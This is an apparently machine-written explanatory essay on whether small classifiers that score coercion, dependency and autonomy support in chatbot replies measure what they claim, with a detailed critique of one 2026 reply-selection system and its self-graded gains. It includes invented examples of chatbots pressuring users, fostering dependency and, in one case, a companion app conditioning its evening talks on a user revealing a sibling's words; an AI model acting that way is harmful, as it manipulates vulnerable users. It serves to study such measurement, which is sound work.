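# Construct validity of small classifiers that score coercion, dependency and autonomy support in dialogue

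## What these classifiers do and what construct validity means

A chatbot that offers emotional support, coaching or advice can harm a user without saying anything toxic or dangerous. It can push the user towards a choice, encourage them to come back whenever they need reassurance, or make a decision that was theirs to make. Some developers train small language models to detect such replies. Each model takes a reply, often with part of the conversation before it, and gives it a numerical score for one quality: coercion, dependency, or autonomy support (help that leaves people acting on their own choices). Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which such a score measures the quality it is named after.

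In *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, Manir and Oates (2026) trained four such models to choose a chatbot's replies. A sample user from the paper makes a good test case. This student has exams coming up, has a rule against all-nighters and prefers encouragement to pressure, but now feels behind and is thinking of staying up all night. Suppose the chatbot answers: "You promised yourself no all-nighters. Close the laptop, go to bed, and message me as soon as you wake up so I can plan your day." Suppose also that three models, each scoring from 1 to 5, return 3.4 for coercion, 3.9 for dependency and 2.2 for autonomy support.

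No instrument can verify the score of 3.4 the way a tape measure can verify a person's height. Given the same words, one reader will find a friendly reminder of a rule that the student made, and another will find three orders and some guilt.

### Small evaluators and prompted judges

A small evaluator usually consists of a scoring head and an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of writing more text. DistilRoBERTa, the encoder that Manir and Oates used, has about 82 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what a modern chatbot has. The software splits the input into word fragments, the encoder computes a vector for each, and a pooling step reduces these to a single vector *h*. The head then computes the score as a weighted sum, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. During training, the developer supplies replies that people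 have rated, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to shrink the average gap between score and rating. The definition of coercion appears only in the instructions to the raters, and the developer labels the output "coercion".

A prompted judge is a large language model that scores text against a written rubric, without being trained for the task. It picks the level whose description fits best and can add written feedback. The definition is part of the prompt, so the developer can change it in a minute. However, *RubriX* (2026) points out that the model reprocesses the whole rubric at every judgment, so the computation required grows with the number of levels and the length of their descriptions.

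The clearest reason to train a small evaluator is that it costs less to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports costs per million requests of $7.03 to $10.90 for trained encoders and $463.20 to $2,701.89 for prompted models. The gap matters most when a system scores every candidate reply before showing one. Scoring five candidates on three constructs would take fifteen evaluator calls per turn, so a million turns would cost roughly $105 to $164 with trained encoders. A prompted model that returned all three scores at once would still need five calls per turn, or at least $2,300 per million turns.

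Speed is a less certain advantage. The MiniLM judge in *PoQ-Judge* (2026), a small encoder, takes 13 milliseconds per judgment. But in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, the encoder RoBERTa was slower than GPT-4o in one comparison, with a median response time of 622 milliseconds against 345, and faster in another, at 133 against 377. Small encoders also help with privacy, because a developer can run them on its own machines instead of sending users' conversations to an outside company.

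A small evaluator can be accurate. The trained encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) agreed with humans as well as or better than prompted judges up to 70 times larger. However, it judged whether answers were correct given a reference answer, and there is no reference answer for coerciveness. Training for the task also matters a great deal. In *PoQ-Judge*, the best trained encoder correlated 0.747 with reference scores for answer quality, whereas an existing encoder trained to detect logical entailment correlated −0.363, meaning it tended to give better answers lower scores.

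Developers use the scores to monitor a deployed chatbot (by flagging conversations above some threshold), to compare systems on the same test prompts, and to select the best-scoring reply from several candidates. An error that is harmless in one use can invalidate another. If a classifier adds half a point of coercion to every reply, the difference between two chatbots stays the same, but the monitoring threshold flags the wrong conversations. If it adds half a point only to long replies, the wordier chatbot scores worse than it should and selection favors short replies.

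### Three accounts of validity

A construct is a quality that people cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to check such an inference. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales by correlating its scores with sales, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has only other imperfect indicators to compare against, and so has to ask whether the whole pattern of results fits.

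Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might equally measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further results show that it correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"). For a coercion score, the network might include predictions that the score rises when a writer adds a threat or an appeal to guilt, falls when the writer adds a real option to decline, agrees with the ratings of people who study coercive relationships, and is unaffected by spelling. If these predictions failed repeatedly, the claim that the score measures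 coercion would have to be rejected.

On this account, validity is a matter of degree, and rough arithmetic can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a coercion score correlates .40 with reply length, which is irrelevant to coercion as defined. Then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the score's reliable variation has nothing to do with coercion. If the score also correlates .60 with an imperfect but relevant measure, coercion tentatively accounts for at least 36 per cent, so its share is between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl worked through the same figures for a test of creativity. But Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

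*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick's 1995 restatement of a view from 1989, applies validity to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself, because scores depend on the people and the setting as well as on the test. Evidence that a dependency score works for monitoring adult users of a study coach therefore does not justify using it to select replies to bereaved teenagers. Messick also applied the idea beyond personal traits, to attributes of groups, situations and objects, so it can cover the coerciveness of a reply. Two problems recur throughout this account, and a single evaluator can easily have both. A measure can be too narrow (construct underrepresentation), as when a coercion evaluator detects threats but misses guilt. It can also respond to features unrelated to what it is meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance), as when the evaluator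 reacts to any imperative verb, even "breathe".

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this. They held that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the scores. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues more fully that validity is a property of a test, while validation is the activity of finding out whether a test has that property. It also argues that the kinds of validity theorists list are research methods, and that correlation is too weak a standard because almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent. On this view, validity is a yes-or-no matter, and how well a test measures its attribute is a separate, technical question.

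The causal view contributes a good test, which is to check whether the score changes when only a reply's coerciveness is edited and stays the same when everything else is edited. As a standard for evaluators, however, the bare definition seems too lenient. Because Borsboom treats bias as a separate problem, a score that responds slightly to coercion and mostly to length would satisfy both conditions, yet no developer should select replies with it. The definition is perhaps also too strict, since it is not obvious that "the coerciveness of this reply" exists as one attribute with a definite amount. The current professional standards for testing stay close to Messick. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* (Austin and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores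 for a proposed use. For a small evaluator, that means the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the output as a measure of the named construct.

### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this tradition to machine learning researchers. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and their measure of it as the same thing. One of their examples is software that US health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted future care costs and treated them as care needs. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one system only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. A model could predict costs very accurately and still make this mistake. Similarly, reproducing raters' labels on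 held-out replies shows that an evaluator has learned the labels, but not that the labels track coercion.

Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about meaning. Suppose one developer counts only threats as coercion and another includes guilt and fear. Evidence that satisfies the second developer will convince the first that the classifier measures something else. Cronbach and Meehl had made the same observation about "aggressiveness". More data will not resolve the dispute, because the developers disagree about what "coercion" should cover.

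*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who take a convenient distance between text representations and call it "novelty" or "creativity", although topic, style and length all affect it. Small evaluators have the advantage of learning from human labels, but a developer can just as easily give their scores a name that claims more than they measure. The same concern applies to prompted judges, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

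### Reliability and the kinds of evidence

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across raters or repetitions, and it is easy to confuse with validity. Suppose experts correctly rate five replies for coercion. A developer then builds two evaluators, A and B, and trains each one twice from different random starting points.

| Reply | Experts | A, first copy | A, second copy | B, first copy | B, second copy |
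|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The two copies of A have a correlation of 1.0 with each other but zero with the experts' scores. The copies of B correlate only .7 with each other, but each correlates .8 with the experts' scores. Anyone who checked only consistency would keep A. Running one trained encoder twice on the same text would be even less informative, since it normally returns the same number both times.

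Low reliability is still a warning about validity. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability does not change that fast, so something other than teaching affected the score.

Researchers divide the evidence for validity into several types, most of which Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) define for text models in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*. Content validity means that a measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Convergent validity means that it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it differs from measures of other constructs, so a coercion score should correlate with a rudeness score only as much as coercion and rudeness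 themselves do. Criterion validity is the relation between the score and an outside judgment or outcome, such as whether users later report having felt pressured.

Austin and colleagues describe a good example of convergent and discriminant evidence. The developers of a questionnaire on truthful communication wrote down in advance how it should correlate with 32 other scales. They predicted .58 with honesty, .10 with openness and −.48 with a scale of habitual bullshitting, and found .61, .00 and −.45. Committing to numbers beforehand is what gives the result its force, because almost any pattern looks reasonable afterwards. (Psychologists have a standard layout for such comparisons, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several constructs with several ways of measuring them.)

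Agreement with a set of ratings supports a classifier's validity only to the extent that the ratings are themselves valid. A small evaluator trained on a prompted judge's scores will agree with the judge, including on the judge's mistakes. Human experts' ratings can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They remark that straightening the blotter may be no better a sample of rigidity than the test that the psychiatrist's rating is supposed to check.

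### Why relational constructs are harder

Coercion, dependency and autonomy support are relational constructs. They describe how one party treats or depends on another, so the same words can deserve different scores in different relationships. By contrast, a word list can work fairly well for filtering profanity because most of the evidence is in the words themselves, though context matters there too.

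The same words can mean different things depending on what the user has asked for. "Close the laptop, go to bed" is pressure for a student who asked not to be pressured, but more or less the service requested for one who asked for a strict coach. Power also matters. A chatbot cannot dock anyone's pay, but a lonely user who relies on it for company has something to lose if the warmth stops, and may find an instruction harder to ignore than other users would. People also react differently to the same message, which can make one student feel looked after and another feel watched. Dependency may be the hardest to judge from a single message, because it builds up over time. One invitation to check in tomorrow is ordinary, but the fortieth is not when the user has stopped calling friends.

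An evaluator that sees only the reply must give it the same score for every user. If careful judges would rate a reply 2 for half of users and 4 for the other half, the score that minimises the average squared error is 3, which is one point off for everyone, and more training data won't change that. Adding the conversation to the input helps with whatever the conversation records, but that doesn't include how the user will react to a reply they haven't read yet.

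## A worked case: four small evaluators that choose a chatbot's replies

In the system that Manir and Oates described in April 2026, the scores of four small evaluators determine which reply a user sees. They use the same four evaluators to measure the improvement. They report enough numbers for a reader to rework the main result, which then looks rather different.

### From template to chosen reply

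Manir and Oates built a benchmark of 2,000 dialogues from templates, covering six categories of failure. These include reassurance dependence (the user keeps coming back to hear that everything is fine), manipulative care, overprotection, and boundary inconsistency (the chatbot respects a limit at one point and ignores it at another). They chose synthetic dialogues partly for privacy and partly because such failures are hard to isolate in real conversations.

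Each prompt begins with the user's goals, boundaries and preferences, and a vulnerability score (0.72 for the student with exams coming up). Some remembered facts follow, and then the conversation. The chatbot is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, trained further on example responses.

The chatbot writes five candidate replies. Four differ only in how randomly their words are chosen, which developers control with temperature (higher values give unlikely words a better chance) and top-p (the model picks only from the most likely words whose probabilities add up to this value). The nearly deterministic "greedy" candidate has a temperature of 0.2, and the other three have 0.55, 0.80 and 1.05. The fifth candidate takes its settings from a "care signal", a number from 0 to 1 that a separate network computes as an estimate of the user's vulnerability. A signal of 0.72 gives a temperature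 of 0.61 and a top-p of 0.86, which fall between the settings of two other candidates. The signal makes the chatbot's wording more predictable, but it isn't an instruction to be gentler.

Four evaluators, all built on DistilRoBERTa, then score each candidate from 1 to 5 for autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness. That makes twenty scores per turn, from a model that Hugging Face's *Model Card for DistilRoBERTa base* puts at about twice the speed of RoBERTa-base, the larger model it imitates. The software combines the four scores into a utility and returns the candidate with the highest value:

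*U* = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

A small penalty for long replies is optional. The authors set the weights by hand and suggest that later work could learn them from human preferences. With these weights, one point less coercion raises utility as much as 3.6 points more supportiveness, which is most of that scale. Suppose a warm reply scores 4 for autonomy, 2 for dependency, 2 for coercion and 5 for supportiveness, giving it a utility of 1.25. A curt "It's up to you" that scores 4, 1, 1 and 1 on the same scales has a utility of 2.10, so it would be chosen over the warm reply.

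The paper's appendix has an example with four candidates. The last column below applies the formula to the scores.

| Candidate | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Utility as printed | Utility from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sample 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| Sample 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Care-conditioned | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 2.80 |

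The length penalty cannot explain the mismatch, because it can only lower a utility and the greedy candidate's printed value is higher than the formula allows. Both columns rank the candidates in the same order, so the printed values are probably illustrative.

A more serious doubt is that the evaluators may not receive the user's boundaries and preferences. In the paper's notation, each evaluator takes the dialogue history and the reply, while the boundaries and preferences are in a separate variable. If the software follows the notation, the coercion evaluator cannot distinguish the student with exams from one who wants a strict coach, unless the conversation reveals the difference.

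### Where the gain of 0.25 comes from

On 200 test items, the fine-tuned chatbot without selection averaged a utility of 0.162. The full system, which picks from the five candidates, averaged 0.412. A version trained with preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse replies) came within 0.07 of the full system. Because utility is a weighted sum, the full system's gain of 0.25 over the chatbot without selection is the sum of one part from each evaluator.

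| Evaluator | Weight | Change in average score | Contribution to utility | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | −1.25 | about −0.16 | 0.20 | 81% |
| Dependency | −1 | about −0.025 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Autonomy support | +1 | about +0.02 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Supportiveness | +0.35 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0% |

Manir and Oates call the total "autonomy-preserving utility", but the autonomy score hardly moved. It rose by 0.02, equivalent to one reply in fifty going up one level. The dependency score improved only slightly more. Nearly all of the improvement in the total came from the coercion score, which fell by about 0.16, equivalent to one reply in six dropping one level. The extra weight on coercion explains little of this imbalance, since coercion would still account for nearly four-fifths of the movement if all the weights were equal.

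The main result therefore depends on one evaluator. If the coercion evaluator measures coercion, the system has made the chatbot slightly less coercive and left dependency and autonomy roughly unchanged. If it measures something else, such as how often replies contain imperatives, very little of the gain remains.

The supportiveness scores are also odd, because three of the four systems compared have exactly the same average, 3.615, which is a total of 723 points over 200 items. Systems that write different replies should rarely get the same total if their scores depend on those replies. The scores may depend mainly on the conversation, which is the same for every system, or the evaluator may give almost everything a similar score. Either way, the supportiveness term would have almost no influence on which candidate wins. It would also undermine the abstract's claim that the system maintains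 "comparable supportiveness", because an evaluator that cannot tell replies apart would not detect a loss of warmth. Reporting how much the score varies among the five candidates for a single prompt could settle the matter.

### Choosing and grading with the same scores

The system picks the reply that the evaluators score highest, and the authors then report that the evaluators score its replies highly. As long as the greedy reply is one of the five candidates, the chosen reply can never have a lower utility than the greedy reply, however bad the evaluators are.

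If an evaluator gave each reply a fixed but arbitrary coercion score, spread evenly between 1 and 5, a reply picked at random would average 3 and the lowest-scoring of five would average about 1.7. Choosing the lowest would reduce measured coercion by 1.3 points, eight times the fall that Manir and Oates found, but users would notice no difference.

Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined a common brain-imaging procedure that selects the locations that respond to a task and then uses the same data to test whether they respond to it. The procedure appeared to decode which task a person was doing with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it did about equally well on random numbers. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis.

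The usual remedy is to test on fresh data, which works when a high score came from luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small set of questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The questions had known answers, so the unseen ones could be used to measure true accuracy. Fresh prompts would not help Manir and Oates in the same way. If their coercion evaluator wrongly favors polite phrasing, it will do so on every new prompt, both when it helps to choose the reply and when it grades it.

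The chosen replies need to be scored with a different measure, and research on machine translation shows that even this may not be enough. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the problem metric interference. In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 versions of each English-to-Chinese translation, and the software used COMET, a trained quality metric, to choose one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Scores on two simpler metrics, which count the characters or words shared with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and from 44.5 to 40.2. Most of the other trained metrics agreed with COMET, but Pombal and colleagues warn that metrics with similar training data and architecture can share its errors. A fifth DistilRoBERTa model trained on the same rubric labels would therefore be a poor check on the first four.

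Human ratings in public competitions have revealed the gap. At the WMT24 translation contest, automatic metrics ranked a system that chose its outputs with COMET first in every language pair, but human raters did not. A year later, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic scores might favor systems that select among candidates. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the system leading all but one of the automatic rankings did considerably worse with human raters.

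Manir and Oates's replies may still have improved. Pombal and colleagues also note that people consistently prefer translations chosen with a quality metric to those produced without one. But those metrics have long been compared with human ratings, and there is almost no record of such comparisons for the evaluators here. Manir and Oates report that the network behind the care signal correlates .668 with vulnerability on held-out data, but they give no matching figure for the four evaluators, either in the appendix describing them or in the defense of their validity.

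*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used a better design. It chose translations with one fixed metric, graded them with five others and added human ratings for English to Japanese. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter test in medicine. In their view, a judge whose scores select a system's prompt or train its model becomes part of the treatment, and should not supply the only evidence that the treatment works. They want independent assessors to compare the new version with the old one on cases that played no part in development, without knowing which system wrote each response or how the judge scored it. In one study they cite, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by the study's judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another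 model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

### A maximum that falls below the baseline

Manir and Oates also tested their system with selection but without the care signal. Its average utility was 0.025, well below the baseline's 0.162. The appendix calls the first candidate the "greedy baseline". If that is the same reply that earned 0.162 on average, a rule that picks the candidate with the highest utility should do at least as well on every prompt, so its average should not be lower.

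The size of the drop is also hard to explain. The care-conditioned candidate reportedly wins in 17 per cent of test examples. If the test merely removed that candidate, the winner would stay the same for the other 83 per cent of prompts. The entire fall from 0.412 to 0.025 would then have to come from the 17 per cent, at an average loss of about 2.3 utility points per prompt, which is nine times the whole system's gain.

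Something else probably changed between the two runs, but it is unclear what. The pool without the care signal may have lacked the greedy reply. The length penalty may have counted in the selection but not in the reported average, so short replies with lower utilities won. In the paper's notation, the system also chooses the best reply within a risk limit that depends on the care signal, so removing the signal may have ruled out good candidates. A different model version or an error could produce the same pattern. Without an explanation, the comparison cannot show that the care signal helps.

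They cite the 17 per cent as evidence that the signal contributes replies that ordinary sampling would not. But a candidate no better or worse than the other four would win about 20 per cent of the time. On 200 items, that is 40 wins, and the care-conditioned candidate had 34.

### One annotator and ten conversations

The paper contains two checks from outside the benchmark. In the first, a single annotator judged 24 items and preferred the new system on 14 of them and the old one on 10. Tossing a coin for each item would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time (exact two-sided *p* ≈ .54). The result is compatible with a true preference rate for the new system of anywhere from about 37 to 78 per cent. The new system would have had to win 18 of the 24 to pass the conventional threshold for significance. If people prefer it 58 per cent of the time, as this annotator did,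 a study would need roughly 280 comparisons to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the preference. Because only one person judged the items, we also don't know whether another annotator would have agreed.

Manir and Oates accurately describe the pilot as showing "directional agreement" with the automated scores, but agreement in direction can easily occur by chance.

For the second check, they applied the evaluators to ten emotional-support conversations from the ESConv dataset. The average scores were 2.26 for dependency and 2.08 for coercion, both notably higher than on the synthetic benchmark. The authors attribute the lower utility to the greater difficulty of real conversations. Evaluators trained on template-made text may also score other kinds of text unreliably, which would explain the result equally well. Human ratings of the same replies could distinguish between the two explanations,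 but the check included none. The authors write in the abstract that this test, too, agreed in direction with the automated metrics, but those metrics were the only measurement taken. The test also left out the selection step, which the authors postponed because of the computation it required.

ESConv could have supported a much better test. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021, *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*) built it by pairing crowdworkers who wanted help with others they had trained as supporters. About three-quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the help-seeker had at the time. Help-seekers rated the supporter's helpfulness from one to five stars after every two messages, producing 6,213 ratings, and reported the intensity of their emotion before and after the chat. The original collection has 1,053 conversations, though *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for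 Mental Health Support* (2025) gives the number as 1,300. Ten conversations are under one per cent of either total.

Manir and Oates could have run their supportiveness evaluator on the human supporters' messages and checked whether its scores rose with the star ratings. This would have been an easy way to find out whether the evaluator distinguishes between replies at all. The test would have been limited, because about 80 per cent of the ratings are four or five stars, which leaves little variation to predict. This is partly because Liu and colleagues kept only the conversations that met their quality criteria. Helpfulness also can't stand in for the other three constructs, since a lonely user might give five stars to a message that makes them more dependent.

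### The authors' defense

In an appendix on evaluator validity, Manir and Oates address the main objection, that the system has merely learned to get good scores from its evaluators. They give two reasons to think otherwise. One is the 24-item pilot. The other is that the gain comes mostly from lower dependency and coercion scores while supportiveness stays constant, which they take as a sign that the replies did not just become longer or change superficially.

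The second argument relies on the evaluators whose validity is in question. Supportiveness scores would stay constant if the evaluator worked and warmth had not changed, but they would also stay constant if the scores did not depend on the reply. A superficial change also need not affect all four scores. Replacing "go to bed" with "you might want to go to bed" could lower the coercion score and leave the others unchanged, whether or not the student felt less pressure. Average reply lengths would address the worry about verbosity more directly.

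Their defense of the synthetic benchmark is stronger. They present it as a controlled setting for studying particular failures, not as a simulation of real conversations, and that is a reasonable place to start. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot forgets a user's boundary after several turns needs dialogues in which the boundary is known. This justifies the choice of prompts, but it does not validate the scores given to the replies. They acknowledge in the limitations section that a larger human evaluation would provide stronger validation and that the approach needs testing on real conversations. Within those limits, the paper shows that a developer can build such a system cheaply and make its scores move in the intended direction.

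The scores alone cannot show whether the replies improved when their scores did. The paper describes its labels as "rubric-based", but their validity depends on how the rubric defines coercion, and a second person applying it to the same replies might have given different labels. The evaluators may have learned to recognize pressure itself or only the phrases that the templates use for it. Choosing the best-scoring of five replies may have selected the least coercive one or the one whose coercion the evaluator was most likely to miss. Nobody has yet asked trained coders, or users like the student, whether the chosen replies leave people freer to decide for themselves.

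## Turning coercion, dependency and autonomy support into rating scales

To rate a reply for coercion, raters need a list of features they can find in the text, such as a threat, an order or a missing reason, and a rule for how many of them make a 2 and how many a 4. A classifier trained on the ratings learns that list, including its omissions. Psychologists have used questionnaires on autonomy support for decades. Philosophers have long disputed what coercion is, but there is no agreed scale for it. Recent coding schemes for dependency give opposite labels to the same message.

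### Autonomy support

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, holds that people are more likely to change a habit and keep to the change when they feel that they chose it. *The Virtual Care Climate Questionnaire* (Smit, Dima and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a doctor or counselor can support that feeling: acknowledging the person's perspective, giving a clear reason for the change, offering choice, and avoiding controlling language.

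Researchers usually measure autonomy support by asking the person who received it. In the Learning Climate Questionnaire, reproduced in *Perceived Autonomy Support* (2022), students rate 15 statements about an instructor from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. One statement is negative ("I don't feel very good about the way my instructor talks to me"), so scorers subtract its rating from 8 before averaging. Medical researchers have used versions of a six-statement short form to rate physicians (*Perceived Clinician Autonomy Support Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic Onset*, 2026) and dental clinicians (*The Roles of Patients' Authenticity and Accepting External Influence*, 2020). Smit and colleagues adapted the longer medical version for online programs that help people drink less or use less cannabis.

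| Strategy | Classroom, 6 items | Classroom, 15 items | Online program, 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the person's view | Feeling understood; being listened to | The same, plus items on feelings | Advice reflects the user's views and emotions |
| Offering choice | "Choices and options" | The same | The same, plus choosing one's own way to change |
| Giving reasons | None | None (closest: understanding the goals of the course) | Explains why the change would be a good idea |
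| Avoiding controlling language | None | Only the negative item about how the instructor talks | None (closest: not feeling judged) |

An evaluator that uses the six-item form as its rubric could give the highest score to a reply that expresses understanding and offers options, even if the reply also orders the user to do things without giving reasons.

The online version shows how such a gap can arise even when researchers take care over content validity. Smit and colleagues first reworded the medical items, but most of the five experts they consulted said the new versions did not always measure perceived autonomy support. For example, a physician can listen to a patient but a website with no virtual counselor can't, so that item needed new content rather than new wording. Smit and colleagues simplified the wording of 14 items and added four that the experts had asked for, including one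 about the program "telling me what to do" without the user having a say. They then gave all 23 items to 230 drinkers and 228 cannabis users and kept the 15 that fitted a single scale in both groups. The eight they dropped included two about controlling language, the item about being told what to do and one about directive advice.

Selecting items that correlate with each other makes a scale more consistent, but it favors whatever most of the items already cover, so strategies covered by only a few items can be lost. *Psychometric examination of the short version of the learning climate questionnaire* (Yu, Traynor and Levesque-Bristol) analyzed answers from 13,570 people and found the six-item form generally satisfactory, apart from one item that seemed inadequate. This kind of analysis can identify an item that fits badly, but it can't show that the scale is missing an item for a particular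 strategy.

The items on control may have dropped out because control is a separate construct. According to *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting* (2023), autonomy support and control do not lie on one continuum, and some parents show a lot of both. A chatbot can also combine them: "It's completely your decision, but I'd be so disappointed if you gave up now." *Balancing boundaries* (2025) introduced a new coding system for parents, partly to rate autonomy support and psychological control separately. A low autonomy support score is therefore poor evidence of coercion, and a developer needs both scales, as Manir and Oates had.

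Control also seems harder to capture with one number. In *Do Observed Teaching Behaviors Relate to Students' Engagement in Physical Education?* (2021), a trained observer rated teachers on three items for autonomy support and seven for control. The autonomy items had an internal consistency (how closely items vary together, usually between 0 and 1) of 0.83, and the control items only 0.46. Low consistency can mean that the behaviors are rare. It could also mean that teachers who lose their temper are not especially likely to use other forms of control. In that case, a classifier trained mostly on examples of orders may miss attempts to induce guilt.

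### Coercion and the choice of baseline

Philosophers' standard example of coercion is a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint. Many philosophers have held that threats coerce and offers do not. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline situation against which to judge "worse" and "better". *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces this approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick and calls it "coercee-focused", because it explains coercion by what changes for the person threatened.

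Suppose a companion app has chatted with a user every evening for a year, and one night it writes, "I'll only keep up our evening talks if you tell me what your sister said." Refusing would leave the user worse off than they had come to expect, so by that baseline the message is a threat. A moralized baseline is instead what the user is entitled to. Measured against this, the same message is still a threat if the user pays for the evening talks, but it may be an offer to continue them if they were a free extra that nobody had promised.

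Both kinds of baseline cause difficulties in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe an account whose author accepts that Smith coerces Jones if he offers to change his own television habits for a fee and Jones disapproves of those habits strongly enough. Moralized accounts can avoid that result because Smith is entitled to watch television, but a rater who uses one has to know what the people involved owe each other. According to the notes, Alan Wertheimer, who defended a moralized account in 1987, thought several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depended on the question at issue.

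Most of the pressure a chatbot exerts probably involves no threat. "Close the laptop, go to bed" mentions no penalty, so it isn't coercive on a threat-based account. But it is a clear example of controlling language, and many people who ask for a "coercion" score probably have something like that in mind.

Researchers on domestic abuse use a third concept, coercive control, to describe a pattern in which one partner isolates, monitors and regulates the other over months or years. Many of the individual acts look harmless. "Where were you last night?" is an ordinary question between friends, but not when a partner asks it every night and responds to any unsatisfactory answer with a day of silence. Raters who see one message at a time cannot identify this pattern, even with a perfect rubric.

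### One reply under two definitions

The coercion score for the reply to the student with exams depends on how the rubric defines coercion. The reply was: "You promised yourself no all-nighters. Close the laptop, go to bed, and message me as soon as you wake up so I can plan your day." If the rubric defines coercion as stating or implying that the user will be worse off than usual for refusing, the reply would get a 1 out of 5 because it contains no such consequence. If the rubric defines coercion as orders, guilt or pressure without a real choice, the reply would get a 4 because it contains three orders and a reminder of a broken promise, and leaves the student nothing to decide.

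Adding the sentence "If you stay up, I won't make your study plan tomorrow" raises the threat score from 1 to perhaps 4, assuming that the student normally gets a plan. It raises the pressure score from 4 to 5. Replacing the whole original reply with "You could stop here or do one more hour, though you'll remember more if you sleep. Which would you rather?" lowers the pressure score from 4 to 1 and leaves the threat score at 1.

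An evaluator that had learned the threat rubric perfectly would therefore give the same score to two replies that the pressure rubric puts three points apart. The invented evaluator's score of 3.4 for the original reply is far too high under one definition and slightly too low under the other, and a developer can't tell from the score which definition applies.

### Dependency: use, reliance, overreliance and harm

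Someone can talk to a chatbot every day without depending on it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings, and they don't consider it a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, and can occur with or without overreliance.

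The scales had to define dependency by the character of the reliance because no amount of reliance is obviously correct. In research on AI-assisted decisions, a person over-relies by accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong, but there is no equivalent of a wrong answer when a person relies on an AI for comfort.

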